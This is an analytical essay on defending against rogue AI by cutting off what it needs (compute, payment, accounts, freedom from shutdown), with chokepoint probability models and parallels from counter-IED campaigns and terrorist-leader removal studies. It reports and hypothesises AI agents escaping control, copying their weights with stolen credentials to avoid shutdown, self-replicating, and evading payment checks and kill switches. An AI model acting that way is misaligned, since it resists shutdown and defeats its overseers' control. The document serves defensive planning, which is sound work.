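# Defenses that target a rogue AI itself rather than each route of attack

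## The weakest-link argument and defenses aimed at the attacker

A rogue AI is an AI system that takes significant actions that no operator or outside attacker instructed, beyond the control of the people responsible for it. Researchers discussed such systems for years as a hypothetical. By September 2026, companies were building defenses against them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) traces OpenAI's work on these defenses to an incident in which AI agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

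Much of the planning against a rogue AI addresses one route of attack at a time, such as breaking into a power grid or releasing a pathogen. Other defenses try to deny the AI what it needs for any route: hardware to run on, money, working accounts, and freedom from shutdown.

A modern AI system is built around a model, which in practice is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that the system learned in training. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. Training and inference both require compute, meaning chips and time on them, and the most capable models need specialized chips, which are mostly in datacenters. An agent is a model with access to tools (a browser, a command line, perhaps a payment account) that let it act on its own over many steps. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so a rogue agent could exist in many places at once,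 but it can't run anywhere without hardware.

### The argument and who makes it

The weakest-link argument is that a rogue AI could attack in many ways and may need only one to succeed. It also chooses its route after the defenses are in place, so it can look for gaps, and if it is much more capable than the defender, it will find gaps that nobody thought to list. Blocking nine routes out of ten then helps very little, because the tenth stays open.

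The reasoning is older than AI. After its 1984 bombing of a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher, the IRA told her government that "we have only to be lucky once, you will have to be lucky always". People in computer security call the same problem the defender's dilemma. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) assumed his readers already knew this dilemma, in which the intruder needs to exploit only one victim.

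Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) make one form of the argument in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, where they ask whether defensive AI that faithfully follows its operators' intentions could hold off an AI capable of taking over. They describe the attacker's advantage as a "many-to-one" problem. According to their "single domain theorem", the entire defense fails if offense can win in just one domain that suffices for takeover. This is nearly true by definition, since the premise already assumes that winning the domain suffices for takeover, so the argument depends on whether such a domain exists. In estimates they label speculative, they judge that biology currently favors offense strongly and hacking favors it moderately, while persuasion is less clear.

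The theorem does show a limit of layered defense. Safety engineers often compare imperfect safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the attacker has to pass through the whole stack. Otto and SammyDMartin imagine a system that escapes its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer with a link to a weapon of mass destruction, fires once, and threatens to fire again. Such a system would encounter hardly any of society's defenses. They still consider the layered approach the most promising one available, so for them the argument is a warning about where layers fail.

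Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic. He expects that powerful, well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems that roughly match people across most kinds of thinking) would fail in many scenarios to defend against out-of-control ones. His reasons include the imbalance between offense and defense, but also that people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act, and that those systems may lack resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this, which leaves him with drastic options such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI.

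In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that intelligence makes the gap easy to find because it allows what he calls superhuman strategies. These include plans that humans could not have come up with and plans that humans could not recognize as dangerous even while watching them unfold. He thinks such strategies are the main reason AI safety researchers have traditionally distrusted attempts to keep a system safe by boxing it in, and he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the boxed superintelligence: "sooner or later, it will out". Defenders can sometimes notice a plan as it unfolds, though, even if they did not foresee it.

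### The exchange over AI 2027

The fullest public argument over these premises took place in July 2025, when Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, responded to the scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published it that April with Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, an AI with its own goals, Consensus-1, releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin thought this made the last step too easy. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) takes the scenario's rapid technical progress as given and asks what defenders would do with the same progress.

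He would combine three defenses against airborne disease: cleaner indoor air (perhaps a fourfold cut in transmission), tests that tell people within hours that they are infected (threefold), and a modest boost to the immune system (1.5-fold). Together these would cut transmission about eighteenfold, which he estimates is enough to stop even measles from spreading. On hacking, he expects that once good bug-finding AI is openly available, developers will find the flaws in critical software before they release it. On persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI, running locally and loyal to them, as a capable adviser against a super-persuader.

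Buterin argues that an AI that already holds a powerful position has a reason not to attack if the attack has a high probability of even partly failing. He does not claim that these measures would make anyone safe. His argument challenges the premise that one success is enough, since a partly successful attack can be a disaster for its victims and still not be worth the risk to the attacker.

Kokotajlo reposted the essay, and Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, replied with the weakest-link argument. Buterin had examined each tool in the scenario and judged it inadequate, but Demski argued that a real superintelligence would probably use a mechanism better than any specific plan people can name. Demski added that in this scenario AIs would also develop the defensive technology, and the best AIs would all be in one coalition, so they could fail to invent a filter or vaccine that would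 block a takeover, or invent a bad one.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, concedes more than Demski does. He agrees that a rival AI with good goals, backed by a technology company, could foil any particular strategy with prepared countermeasures, but he doesn't expect such a rival to be there in time. He thinks companies will have merged or folded, and that an AI with a six-month lead might think of a strategy its pursuers missed, or sabotage their defenses. Tom Davidson, another commenter, was not persuaded that a six-month lead would be decisive, because a takeover and the rollout of physical defenses would both take years.

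Demski's first point is hard to answer, partly because it would apply equally to any list of defended routes, however long. It is a good reason to distrust such lists, but it leaves open what resources the unnamed plan would need and who would pay for it.

### Going after the attacker instead

A route-agnostic defense works against an attacker whichever route it takes. Suppose a rogue agent runs on rented cloud machines and has two plans, one to break into a power grid through a flaw in its control software and one to order materials for a pathogen. The grid company can end the first plan by fixing the flaw, but this doesn't affect the second. If the cloud company instead notices the agent and turns off every machine it runs on, it ends both plans, and any others that no human had imagined, without having to work out what the agent was planning.

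Bejtlich described a similar pattern in ordinary computer break-ins, which he called the intruder's dilemma. Even if an intruder needs only one victim, the defender can respond after detecting a single sign of the intruder's presence. These signs multiply as the intruder moves from system to system, so "the bigger the incident, the more likely someone is going to notice". Carlsmith also argues that recognizing an AI's bad behavior while it happens is substantially easier than finding and patching every opportunity for it beforehand. He mentions monitoring worldwide compute use as one way to do this, but he is more interested in oversight close to the AI's own working environment, where there are fewer variables to control. How much a shared requirement improves the defender's odds depends on how many routes of attack pass through it.

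Buterin objects on principle to relying on defenses aimed at the attacker. He wants defenses to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less, because he thinks hunting wolves tends to require a dominant power with universal surveillance, which a powerful AI could subvert and use to attack. Kokotajlo replies that sometimes there is no choice. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone armor against every weapon isn't feasible. He would decide case by case. Buterin's worry still deserves weight, since the power to cut off anyone's computing or money is worth capturing. But Buterin also supports a measure that targets the attacker. He favors a treaty to regulate the most advanced hardware, and a limit on chips constrains a rogue AI whatever it plans to do with them.

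### What the attacker has to have

Proposals of this kind fall into four families, which differ in the need they assume.

Watching for unusual resource acquisition relies on the assumption that a rogue AI must gain computing power, money, accounts or human help beyond what its operators granted. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting loss of control from publicly available information, describes a hypothetical agent inside an AI company that expects to be modified or shut down. Over several weeks it files legitimate-looking requests for more compute, uses stolen credentials to copy its weights to an outside cloud, and keeps copying itself. Later it pays for machines with cryptocurrency it earned by reporting software flaws to companies that pay for such reports. Each step leaves evidence with some person or organization. The researchers in the scenario notice the unusual resource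 use, but by then several copies are running outside the company.

Controlling compute depends on fewer assumptions about the attacker's ambitions, because even an agent that never grows needs chips for as long as it acts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats compute as the main point of intervention, through limits on who gets large numbers of advanced chips and through monitoring or switching off the chips in use. It separates restrictions on training from restrictions on inference, which matters for a rogue AI because restrictions on training come too late once somebody has trained the dangerous model. Compute controls are weakest for small hardware. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers, unless very capable models have already spread or dangerous activities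 come to need very little compute, and they consider the technology for monitoring such machines far from ready.

A shutdown capability is the tested ability to stop a system, including all its copies, on command. This defense assumes that a rogue AI needs to keep running and that it runs on machines some responsible party can identify and reach. Axios points out that there is no single off switch, because strong AI systems run across many computers at once. Companies can instead cut off what an agent depends on. Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft, lets an operator halt one request, one agent or an entire company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent relies on. It presumably could not stop an agent that had obtained credentials elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues judge shutdown relatively straightforward while an AI runs only in datacenters, but possibly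 infeasible once it has spread widely across personal computers.

Tracking payments as a defense depends on the attacker having to pay for things, such as servers or people's labor. The usual tool is the know-your-customer rule, which requires a bank or cloud company to verify who its clients are. Barnett and colleagues suggest strong checks of this sort, or proof that the customer is human, at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance platforms such as Upwork. An attacking AI could get around these checks by stealing. Otto and SammyDMartin note that, unlike a law-abiding defensive AI, it can spread to any server it manages to hack and hire people with money from hacked accounts. It pays no rent on a hacked server, but the people it hires still expect payment, which has to travel through someone's system.

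### Is the need real, and can anyone deny it in time?

One question about every defense of this type, from campaigns against bomb-makers to laws on AI kill switches, is whether it blocks something the attacker needs on every route. The escape-and-threaten plan that Otto and SammyDMartin imagine requires a host computer and one gullible human but no money or growth, so a bank would never detect it. These defenses would also do little about Consensus-1, which by 2030 is trusted by its makers and governments and builds factories in the open. Its owners have already given it what it would otherwise have to acquire secretly. The case for cutting off resources is therefore strongest for an AI that has escaped its operators and has to support itself.

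Even if a rogue agent needs compute, it may have dozens of places to get it, whether by renting it, stealing it or tricking someone into lending it. If one careless provider is enough, the weakest-link argument applies again, this time to suppliers rather than routes of attack.

The other question is whether the defender can recognize what the AI needs and deny it in time. Carlsmith writes that the defender could fail because checking enough of what an AI does may take too many resources, or because the AI packs its harmful actions into a burst too short for a timely response. He is skeptical of any safety plan that depends on closing off a full superintelligence's options, though he thinks making success harder could still affect what it chooses to attempt. He is more hopeful about systems below that level, whose strategies people are more likely to recognize.

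Recognizing them also requires access. Bejtlich observed in 2009 that detection depends on how much the defender can see, and that security teams often can't control this because they don't own the computers. The problem is harder with an escaped AI, because the cloud company has the usage logs, the bank has the payment records, and the developer who knows how its model behaves may have neither.

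## When one shared requirement closes many routes

In the weakest-link argument, routes of attack relate to each other by "or". Inside a single route the word is "and". To attack a power grid, an agent needs a flaw in the control software, and a machine to work from, and enough time before somebody turns it off. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from an industry body for cloud security, calls this an "OR-of-ANDs" structure and writes it as a formula:

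P(breach) = 1 − ∏ₚₐₜₕₛ (1 − ∏ₗₐyₑᵣₛ b)

Here b is the chance that the attacker beats one layer of defense, and ∏ means "multiply together". If the attacker beats each layer 10% of the time, putting three layers on a path lowers its chance of getting through that path to 0.1%. Having 100 such paths to try raises its chance of getting through at least one to about 9.5%.

The formula assumes that the paths are independent, so beating one doesn't make any other easier. Real paths share parts, which can help either side. A stolen password may open several paths, while route-agnostic defenses rely on the fact that one safeguard on a shared part may close several.

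### The smallest cut

In the mathematics of networks, a minimum cut is the smallest set of points whose removal breaks every path from start to finish. Suppose an escaped agent has no hardware of its own. It has to use one payment company to rent machines from either of two cloud companies, and from either of those it can attack any of six targets, which makes twelve paths. A defender could block all twelve by guarding the six targets, the two cloud companies, or only the payment company. The payment company is the minimum cut because it is the smallest of these sets.

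If the agent can also break into a badly secured university server without paying, it can reach all six targets from there. Closing the payment company then leaves six paths open, and the minimum cut grows to two points. Each further server of this kind adds one more. With five of them the minimum cut has six points, so cutting off the agent's resources means closing as many points as defending the six targets directly.

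A basic theorem about networks explains the count: the size of the minimum cut equals the largest number of paths that share no point between start and finish. So the defender mostly has to worry about how many separate ways the agent can get the resource. Adding more targets makes no difference as long as every attack has to start from the same few machines.

*On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (Schrijver, 2012) traces the idea to a secret 1955 report for the US Air Force. T. E. Harris and Frank Ross, a retired general, wanted to know where to cut the Soviet railways. They drew the network as 44 districts joined by 105 links and estimated how much traffic each link could carry. In their version, the best cut is the one with the smallest total capacity, rather than the fewest points. They found that the railways could carry at most 163,000 tons from the Soviet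 Union to Eastern Europe, and that a set of links with exactly that total capacity, which they labeled "The bottleneck", separated the two.

Harris and Ross objected to treating a rail network as a bundle of separate through lines, as most specialists then did, because an air force could knock out every one and leave "alternative routings which can still move the traffic". A defender who closes an agent's known cloud accounts has the same problem.

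### Twenty routes and one chokepoint

A cut on a diagram removes a point completely, but real defenses work only some of the time, so the example below includes probabilities. The numbers are made up and are not estimates about actual AI systems.

Suppose a society faces twenty independent routes of attack and blocks each one with probability 0.95. All twenty defenses hold with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the attacker succeeds 64% of the time. This assumes that the attacker can try every route or find out beforehand which ones are open. A single blind attempt would succeed only 5% of the time. The weakest-link argument therefore holds only if the attacker can scout the defenses, or fail repeatedly, without anyone stopping it.

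Now suppose all twenty routes require rented computing, and the cloud companies together detect the attacker and cut it off 80% of the time. Rented computing is then a chokepoint, a resource or service that many routes depend on and that a defender can watch or cut off. The attacker gets past the cloud companies 20% of the time and still faces the twenty separate defenses, so it succeeds in about 13% of cases (0.20 × 0.64).

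| Defense | How often the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| Each route blocked 95% of the time | 64% |
| Each route blocked 99% of the time | 18% |
| 95% on each route, plus an 80% chokepoint on all twenty | 13% |
| 95% on each route, plus an 80% chokepoint that five routes bypass | 31% |
| 95% on each route, plus a perfect chokepoint that five routes bypass | 23% |

One mediocre chokepoint does better here than blocking every route 99% of the time. To get down to 13% by strengthening routes alone, the defender would have to block each one about 99.3% of the time, which means cutting the failure rate of twenty different defenses to about a seventh of its current level.

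The 13% figure assumes that an attacker who fails at the chokepoint once loses all twenty routes. If the attacker could return under a new name for each route and face a new check that stops it 80% of the time, it would beat each route 1% of the time and succeed 18% of the time overall, the same as if the defender had raised every route to 99%. Copies cause a similar problem. If three copies of an agent face the check independently, and the attack can go ahead once any of them passes, at least one passes 49% of the time and overall success rises to about 31%. Refusing one suspicious purchase therefore protects much less than identifying the buyer and keeping it out.

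Coverage matters as much as strength. Suppose five routes bypass the chokepoint, say because they run on stolen hardware. The defenses on those five all hold with probability 0.95⁵, about 0.77, and the other fifteen routes all stay blocked with probability 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95¹⁵, about 0.89. Multiplying the two gives 0.69, so the attacker succeeds 31% of the time. Even a perfect chokepoint would reduce this to just 23%, which is worse than the 80% chokepoint that covers all twenty routes. A defender with a fairly good chokepoint should probably look for ways around it before spending more to strengthen it.

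An undated essay, *AI Safety Paradox*, gives a reason to think defenders may not need chokepoints. As intelligence gets cheaper, so does finding and closing a route of attack. If closing one route costs c, a defender with budget B can close B/c routes. If the number of routes is finite, a low enough c lets the defender close them all. The essay's example of a finite limit is about 40,000 viable variations of viruses, a figure it credits to an analysis by a computer agent.

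Even with that figure, defenders would have to be almost perfect. If they blocked each of 40,000 independent routes 99.99% of the time, an attacker able to try them all would still succeed 98% of the time. The argument also fails, as the essay concedes, if attackers' costs fall massively and defenders' costs don't. The Cloud Security Alliance gives a reason to expect some of this imbalance in computer security, where AI can find flaws quickly but organizations still have to test and install the fixes. Cheap intelligence would help with both kinds of defense, but a chokepoint gives the defender fewer places to protect.

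### When defending everything stops being worth the cost

The calculation above took the probabilities as given, but economists have also studied what happens when both sides must spend resources to change them. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished two rules for how individual efforts add up to a common good. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution determines the total, as with dikes around an island, where the sea comes in at the lowest one. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest does. A society defending many routes faces the weakest-link rule, while its attacker benefits from the best-shot rule.

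Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than when efforts add together, since any one person's low contribution limits the total. This is mildly encouraging for a chokepoint with several suppliers, but it may not carry over because an islander who neglects a dike floods his own house, while a cloud company that skips a customer check keeps the fee and might bear only a small part of the harm.

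Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modeled a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs only one. With many fronts the defender's expected gain falls to zero, even if it has an advantage at each of them, and it sometimes surrenders without making any effort. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, set out the exact result. Each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total effort spent there, and effort is costly. With n fronts, the defender always fights only if holding everything is worth at least n − 1 times as much to it as a breach is worth to the attacker. Below that threshold it fights with probability

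q = v_D / ((n − 1) v_A)

where v_D and v_A are the values of winning to the defender and the attacker. With twenty fronts and equal stakes, q is 1/19, so the defender gives up about 95% of the time.

With one front and equal stakes, the same formulas give the defender an even chance of winning and a net gain of a quarter of what is at stake. A second front reduces that gain to zero. Reducing twenty fronts to one can therefore make defense worth attempting. "Surrender" in this model only means that the effort of defending outweighs the benefit, and a society facing catastrophe would presumably keep fighting anyway. The result seems more realistic for a small water utility or a hospital with a fixed budget, which may reasonably conclude that it can't defend every front against a capable attacker.

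Research on terrorism compares the two kinds of defense more directly. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, begins with sites where guarding one does not protect the others, then lets the defender also spend on border defense, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, point out that officials may find it fairly easy to choose which targets to strengthen, but harder to weigh that against, say, making it less likely that someone smuggles a weapon across the border. They built a model to compare the two and applied it to critical assets in Wisconsin. In some cases, the split it recommended was substantially better than the historical budget. Officials deciding between patching a power grid and monitoring cloud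 customers would face the same difficulty.

### An attacker that studies the defense

The twenty-route example assumes that the odds on each route stay fixed whatever the attacker learns. Models of terrorism usually drop this assumption. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models an attacker who sees how the defender has spent its resources before choosing a location, and a defender who doesn't know what the attacker prefers. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) also models an intelligent attacker who can see the defense, and uses the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve and the Border Patrol at Yuma, Arizona, as examples.

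An attacker of this sort would notice the five routes that bypass the chokepoint and concentrate on them. If that doubled its chance on each from 5% to 10%, it would succeed on at least one 41% of the time. It could also search for a sixth route. Some gaps open without the attacker's help. Cloud Security Alliance warns that misconfigurations and forgotten exceptions recreate paths that a defender believed it had deleted, so the defender has to keep checking for them.

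People seem to concentrate their attacks. Kovenock and colleagues had 96 Purdue undergraduates play the game with four targets. Attackers went after at most one target more than half the time and all four less than a quarter of the time, although theory predicts that they will spread their effort over all four under the rules described above. The researchers suggest that concentrating attacks may come naturally when one success is enough. Students spending laboratory tokens are weak evidence about a rogue AI, which might run many attempts in parallel with little extra effort.

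The example also counts every successful attack as equally bad. It has only one chokepoint, so it can't show what happens when several chokepoints fail for the same reason.

### Four conditions for a useful chokepoint

The first condition, necessity, is that the attacker must need the resource on every route, or on nearly every route that matters. The example fails this condition because it has five bypass routes. Judging necessity requires considering all the attacker's options, including those that begin with theft or with a person giving the resource away. A defense can stop most known attacks and still fail this condition if the remaining ones are just as harmful.

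Visibility is the defender's ability to tell the attacker's use of the resource from everyone else's. The 80% in the example applies only if the defender can do this. Harris and Ross wrote that cutting a railway depends on how "complete, accurate, and timely" the commander's information is, even though railway tracks are large and fixed. A server that a rogue agent rents may look like any other customer's. A defender who can't tell the agent from innocent customers of the same service has to cut off everyone or no one.

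A lack of substitutes is a separate condition because an attacker may need a resource on every route and still have many places to get it. In the small network, the payment company was a good place to cut until the agent had free servers to break into. The test is whether the attacker finds a replacement after the defender cuts it off, how long this takes, and what the replacement costs.

The last condition is that the defender must act before the attacker finishes, and before it has used the resource to obtain something it can keep. Suppose the cloud companies in the example still catch the attacker 80% of the time, but half of those catches come after the attack is over. The chokepoint then stops only 40% of attacks, and the attacker's success rate rises from 13% to 38%. A cloud company that takes a week to investigate a suspicious account can't stop an attack that takes a day, even if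 the attacker has no other computers to run on.

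## Attack the network: roadside bombs and terrorist groups

In Iraq and Afghanistan, US forces had to decide how to divide their effort between guarding targets and going after the attackers. Their main problem was the improvised explosive device, or IED, a homemade bomb that insurgents often hid beside a road and set off as soldiers passed. Soldiers could search the road or armor their trucks, but the insurgents could choose another road the next day. Whichever road they chose, someone had to pay for the bomb, get the explosives, build it and plant it.

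The Army formed a task force on roadside bombs in late 2003. By 2006 it had grown into a Defense Department body, the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, or JIEDDO. Todd Burnett, its senior enlisted adviser, told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that JIEDDO began by trying to defeat the bomb and then moved into training. He said its main target had since become the network behind the bombs, starting with "the person who is financing it".

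JIEDDO sorted its work into three lines of operation. "Defeat the device" meant equipment such as armor, detectors, and jammers that block the radio signals that set off some bombs. "Train the force" meant preparing soldiers to notice bombs and survive them. "Attack the network" meant going after what JIEDDO described as networks of financiers, bomb makers and trainers, and their supporting infrastructure. JIEDDO mostly supplied information for this third line, including surveillance, biometric records such as fingerprints, and technical studies of the bombs. In August 2006 it opened an intelligence center that worked with more than 30 government and intelligence agencies and helped commanders decide whom to pursue.

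In a made-up example, a bomb-maker builds five bombs a month. Finding one of his bombs prevents one explosion. Capturing him prevents ten if his group needs two months to replace him, but only about one if a trained assistant takes over within a week. Much of the disagreement about attacking networks is over how long replacement takes.

### The targeting cycle

Special operations forces pursued these networks in a cycle that Small Wars Journal's *F3EAD* (2012) divides into six steps: find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze and disseminate. Suppose someone in a district is paying men to plant bombs. Analysts first work out who he is (find) and then where he will be at a particular hour (fix). A team raids the house and captures or kills him (finish). Before leaving, it questions anyone it has detained and collects phones, papers and bomb parts (exploit). Analysts compare this material with what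 they already have (analyze) and send the results to units that can use them (disseminate). One of those units might raid his supplier the next night.

The last three steps distinguish the cycle from an ordinary manhunt. An article in the Australian Army Journal, *F3EA*, describes a shift from "targeting for effect to targeting to learn". Capturing a minor courier may be more useful than killing a commander if the courier's phone leads to ten other people. Small Wars Journal's *F3EAD* (2025) summarizes a recent argument that the cycle's value is its speed, which lets special forces adapt faster than the enemy can make decisions. Information about phone numbers and safe houses presumably goes out of date within days as the group learns who is missing.

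Some evidence supports the emphasis on learning. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* notes that Italian authorities used information from captured leaders of the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, to dismantle the rest of the group. It also cites the commander of the US military's most secretive raiding force, who told the Senate that his troops in Afghanistan had fired their weapons in only about 15% of their 2010 raids. So most of the people they found were probably alive to question.

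Finding and fixing insurgents was expensive. They gathered for an attack and then blended back in with everyone else, so the military needed surveillance that could follow one person through a crowd for days. The cycle works quickly after a first lead but can do little without one.

### Bombs, casualties and audits

The number of soldiers killed or injured by roadside bombs is roughly the number of bombs insurgents plant, times the share that explode near soldiers, times the average number of soldiers each of those explosions hurts. Armor mainly reduces the harm from each explosion, while jammers and training mainly reduce the share of bombs that explode near soldiers. Attacking the network should reduce the number of bombs insurgents plant, so its effect should appear more in bomb counts than in casualty counts.

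In 2008 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives reviewed JIEDDO's claims of success. According to *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008), the subcommittee accepted that IED attacks in Iraq had dropped dramatically from their 2007 levels, but it gave more of the credit to three other developments: the surge of extra US troops, the Anbar Awakening (in which Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq), and a ceasefire by the Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr. It thought better armor, surveillance and tactics, and more tips from local people, might help explain the lower casualty rate. In Afghanistan, IED attacks had increased dramatically over two years.

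The subcommittee also observed that all kinds of insurgent attack in Iraq had fallen together. This suggests that something other than armor and jammers caused the decline, since neither would stop a shooting. It is weaker evidence against the value of attacking the network, because if the same financier pays for bombs and rifles, removing him should reduce both kinds of attack. But a ceasefire and a troop surge would also reduce both.

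Afghanistan is a somewhat better test because attacks rose there even though JIEDDO was also working there. The network campaign evidently could not outweigh whatever was driving the insurgency. It may still have prevented many bombs, but no one can tell from the rising total. To isolate the campaign's effect, researchers would need to compare districts with similar armor, jammers and troop levels, where only some received the extra help pursuing networks.

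Auditors found that the Defense Department was far from keeping records of this kind. *Warfighter Support* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that JIEDDO had neither a way to gauge its effectiveness nor reliable data for doing so. JIEDDO also lacked clear criteria for which training to fund, and had paid for some training that may have been mainly for other purposes. In 2010 GAO followed up with case studies of 56 of the 497 initiatives in JIEDDO's management system. By then JIEDDO had various measures of output, but it still could not reliably measure the overall effect of its spending. Output here means something like the number of detectors delivered or intelligence reports written, which can rise without any effect on the bombs. GAO recommended that each new initiative include a plan for measuring outcomes, and the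 department agreed.

Two years later, in February 2012, GAO found the problem at the department level. The department's stated aim was to eliminate IEDs "as a weapon of strategic influence", but it had never turned this into goals that anyone could act on or check. JIEDDO's new strategic plan, issued the month before, covered only its own projects. GAO had to survey the entire department to find out what the other projects were. It counted 1,340 potentially separate initiatives between fiscal year 2008 and early fiscal year 2012, according to the military news site DefenceTalk. The Center for Public Integrity's *Counter-IED efforts still beset by poor oversight and duplication* (2012) put the cost in the billions of dollars over a decade and noted that the Pentagon still had no way to track whether these efforts were meeting their goals.

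The 2008 subcommittee also worried that JIEDDO's expansion into other threats might dilute its work on bombs. The expansion later became official. According to GAO's *Improvised Threats* (2018), the department renamed JIEDDO the Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Organization and put it under another agency in 2016.

GAO complained in its audits that after several years and billions of dollars, nobody could tell whether the campaign had worked. That is a serious criticism of how the military ran the program, but it doesn't show that attacking networks had no effect.

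### Does removing a leader end the group?

Terrorism researchers have better data on the narrower question of what happens to a group after "decapitation", when a government kills or captures its leader. Three studies from 2009 to 2012 reached conflicting answers, which depended heavily on what each study counted.

*When Heads Roll* (2009), by political scientist Jenna Jordan, examined 298 incidents from 1945 through 2004 that targeted a group's top leader or a senior figure just below. Jordan counted an incident as a success only if the group then stayed inactive for two years, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. By that test, decapitation succeeded 17% of the time. The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011) quotes her finding that 53% of the groups that lost leaders fell apart, compared with 70% of those that didn't. Jordan concluded that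 decapitation is ineffective and often prolongs a group's life. Young, small and ideological groups, such as Marxist ones, were the most vulnerable, while old, large and religious groups were the most resilient.

Bryan Price, an Army major, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2012. His paper *Targeting Top Terrorists* followed 207 groups from 65 countries between 1970 and 2008, generally including only those that had carried out at least four attacks and killed someone. Price estimated a group's risk of ending in each year, given that it had lasted until then, rather than asking whether it collapsed within two years. He used a survival model, like those medical researchers use to compare treated and untreated patients. Groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that didn't, depending on how long he assumed the effect would last.

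Price also found that the effect weakens with age. For a group in its first year, losing a leader multiplies the risk of ending by about 8.8, and the multiplier then shrinks a little every year:

multiplier ≈ 8.76 × e^(−0.073t)

Here t is the number of years after the first. The multiplier halves after about ten years. At twenty years the formula still gives about 2, but Price judged that decapitation may have no effect by then, presumably because the estimate is too uncertain to rule that out.

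Governments may go after insurgent leaders mostly when they are already winning or losing, so a simple before-and-after comparison could give strikes credit or blame for a trend that had already begun. To address this problem, Patrick Johnston, a political scientist at RAND, compared successful attempts to kill or capture top insurgent leaders with failed ones. He collected 118 attempts from 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, of which 46 (39%) succeeded. Success often depends on luck. For example, Russian agents once hid explosives in the car that was due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev to a conference, but his schedule changed and he rode with another driver. If luck decides which attempts succeed, the groups whose leaders escaped show what would have happened to the other groups if their leaders had escaped too.

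In years when an attempt to remove a leader succeeded, the conflict was 27 percentage points more likely to end than in years when one failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. After accounting for region and type of attempt, Johnston found that attacks and deaths also fell. Failed attempts did not make things measurably worse. He cautioned that removing a leader is no "silver bullet" and works best as part of a wider campaign.

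### Why the studies disagree

Jordan's and Price's raw figures point in opposite directions. In Price's data, 70% of the groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008, while fewer than 60% of the others had. The difference may be partly due to short-lived groups, most of which Price left out. A group that carries out two attacks and dissolves within months has little time to lose a leader. Including many such groups raises the collapse rate among groups that kept their leaders, which makes leaving leaders alone look effective. Price's survival model reduces this problem because it compares groups year by year.

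Jordan's 17% is a share of incidents rather than groups, so one durable group can account for many failures. Her 2019 book includes a case study of Hamas, whose leadership survived 81 targeting incidents, according to a review from NDU Press (2023). A group like that counts as much as dozens of groups that each collapsed after one arrest. Counting incidents is right for an official who wants to know whether the next strike will finish a group, but it misleads about how a typical group responds.

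Jordan (2012) responded to Price and Johnston in *Article Review 15*. She pointed out that by Price's figures, only about 30% of groups that lost a leader ended within two years. When a group ends ten years after a strike, something else may well have caused it. She objected that Johnston studied insurgencies, which need not target civilians, and that looking only at top leaders could bias his results toward success. She also thought a real test had to include groups that nobody had targeted, since groups that survive one attempt may face others.

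Johnston had partly addressed this last objection. In a separate analysis, he matched campaign years with a successful attempt, a failed attempt or no attempt. Successful attempts still raised the chance of the conflict ending by about 28 percentage points, while failed ones had almost no effect. He called these results more speculative because matching can only adjust for differences researchers have measured.

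The findings on which groups are vulnerable are hard to reconcile. Jordan found religious groups especially resistant. Price found that religious groups last longer in general but are almost five times as likely as nationalist ones to end after losing a leader. His counts are small, though. Of the 36 religious groups that lost a leader, 16 had ended, compared with 3 of the 17 that hadn't lost one. Jordan and Price agree that older groups cope better. Johnston's estimates suggest that removing a leader may matter even more in campaigns lasting over ten years, but he had only 27 such cases.

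Data on attacks are also less reliable than they appear. In a roundtable on Jordan's book, introduced by Tankel's *No Silver Bullets*, Craig Whiteside of the US Naval War College disputes her attack counts for al-Qaeda in Iraq. Her source, the Global Terrorism Database, lists only five attacks by the group in 2006. Whiteside collected 1,104 of the group's public statements from that year, and over 90% of them claimed at least one attack. Johnston used the same database for his results on attacks and deaths. The period he studied ends in 2003, before the war that Whiteside studies, but similar undercounting could affect other civil wars. Distrust of attack data was part of the reason Price chose to study whether groups ended.

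Johnston's comparison of successes and failures seems the most convincing of the three designs. It supports the fairly modest claim that killing or capturing an insurgency's top leader usually helps the government, but it provides less evidence about removing the financiers and bomb builders JIEDDO was after. Jordan included people just below the top, and Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that she found arresting them more effective than killing them, possibly because they gave their captors information. That fits the reasoning behind the targeting cycle, although Johnston found that killing top leaders worked better than capturing them.

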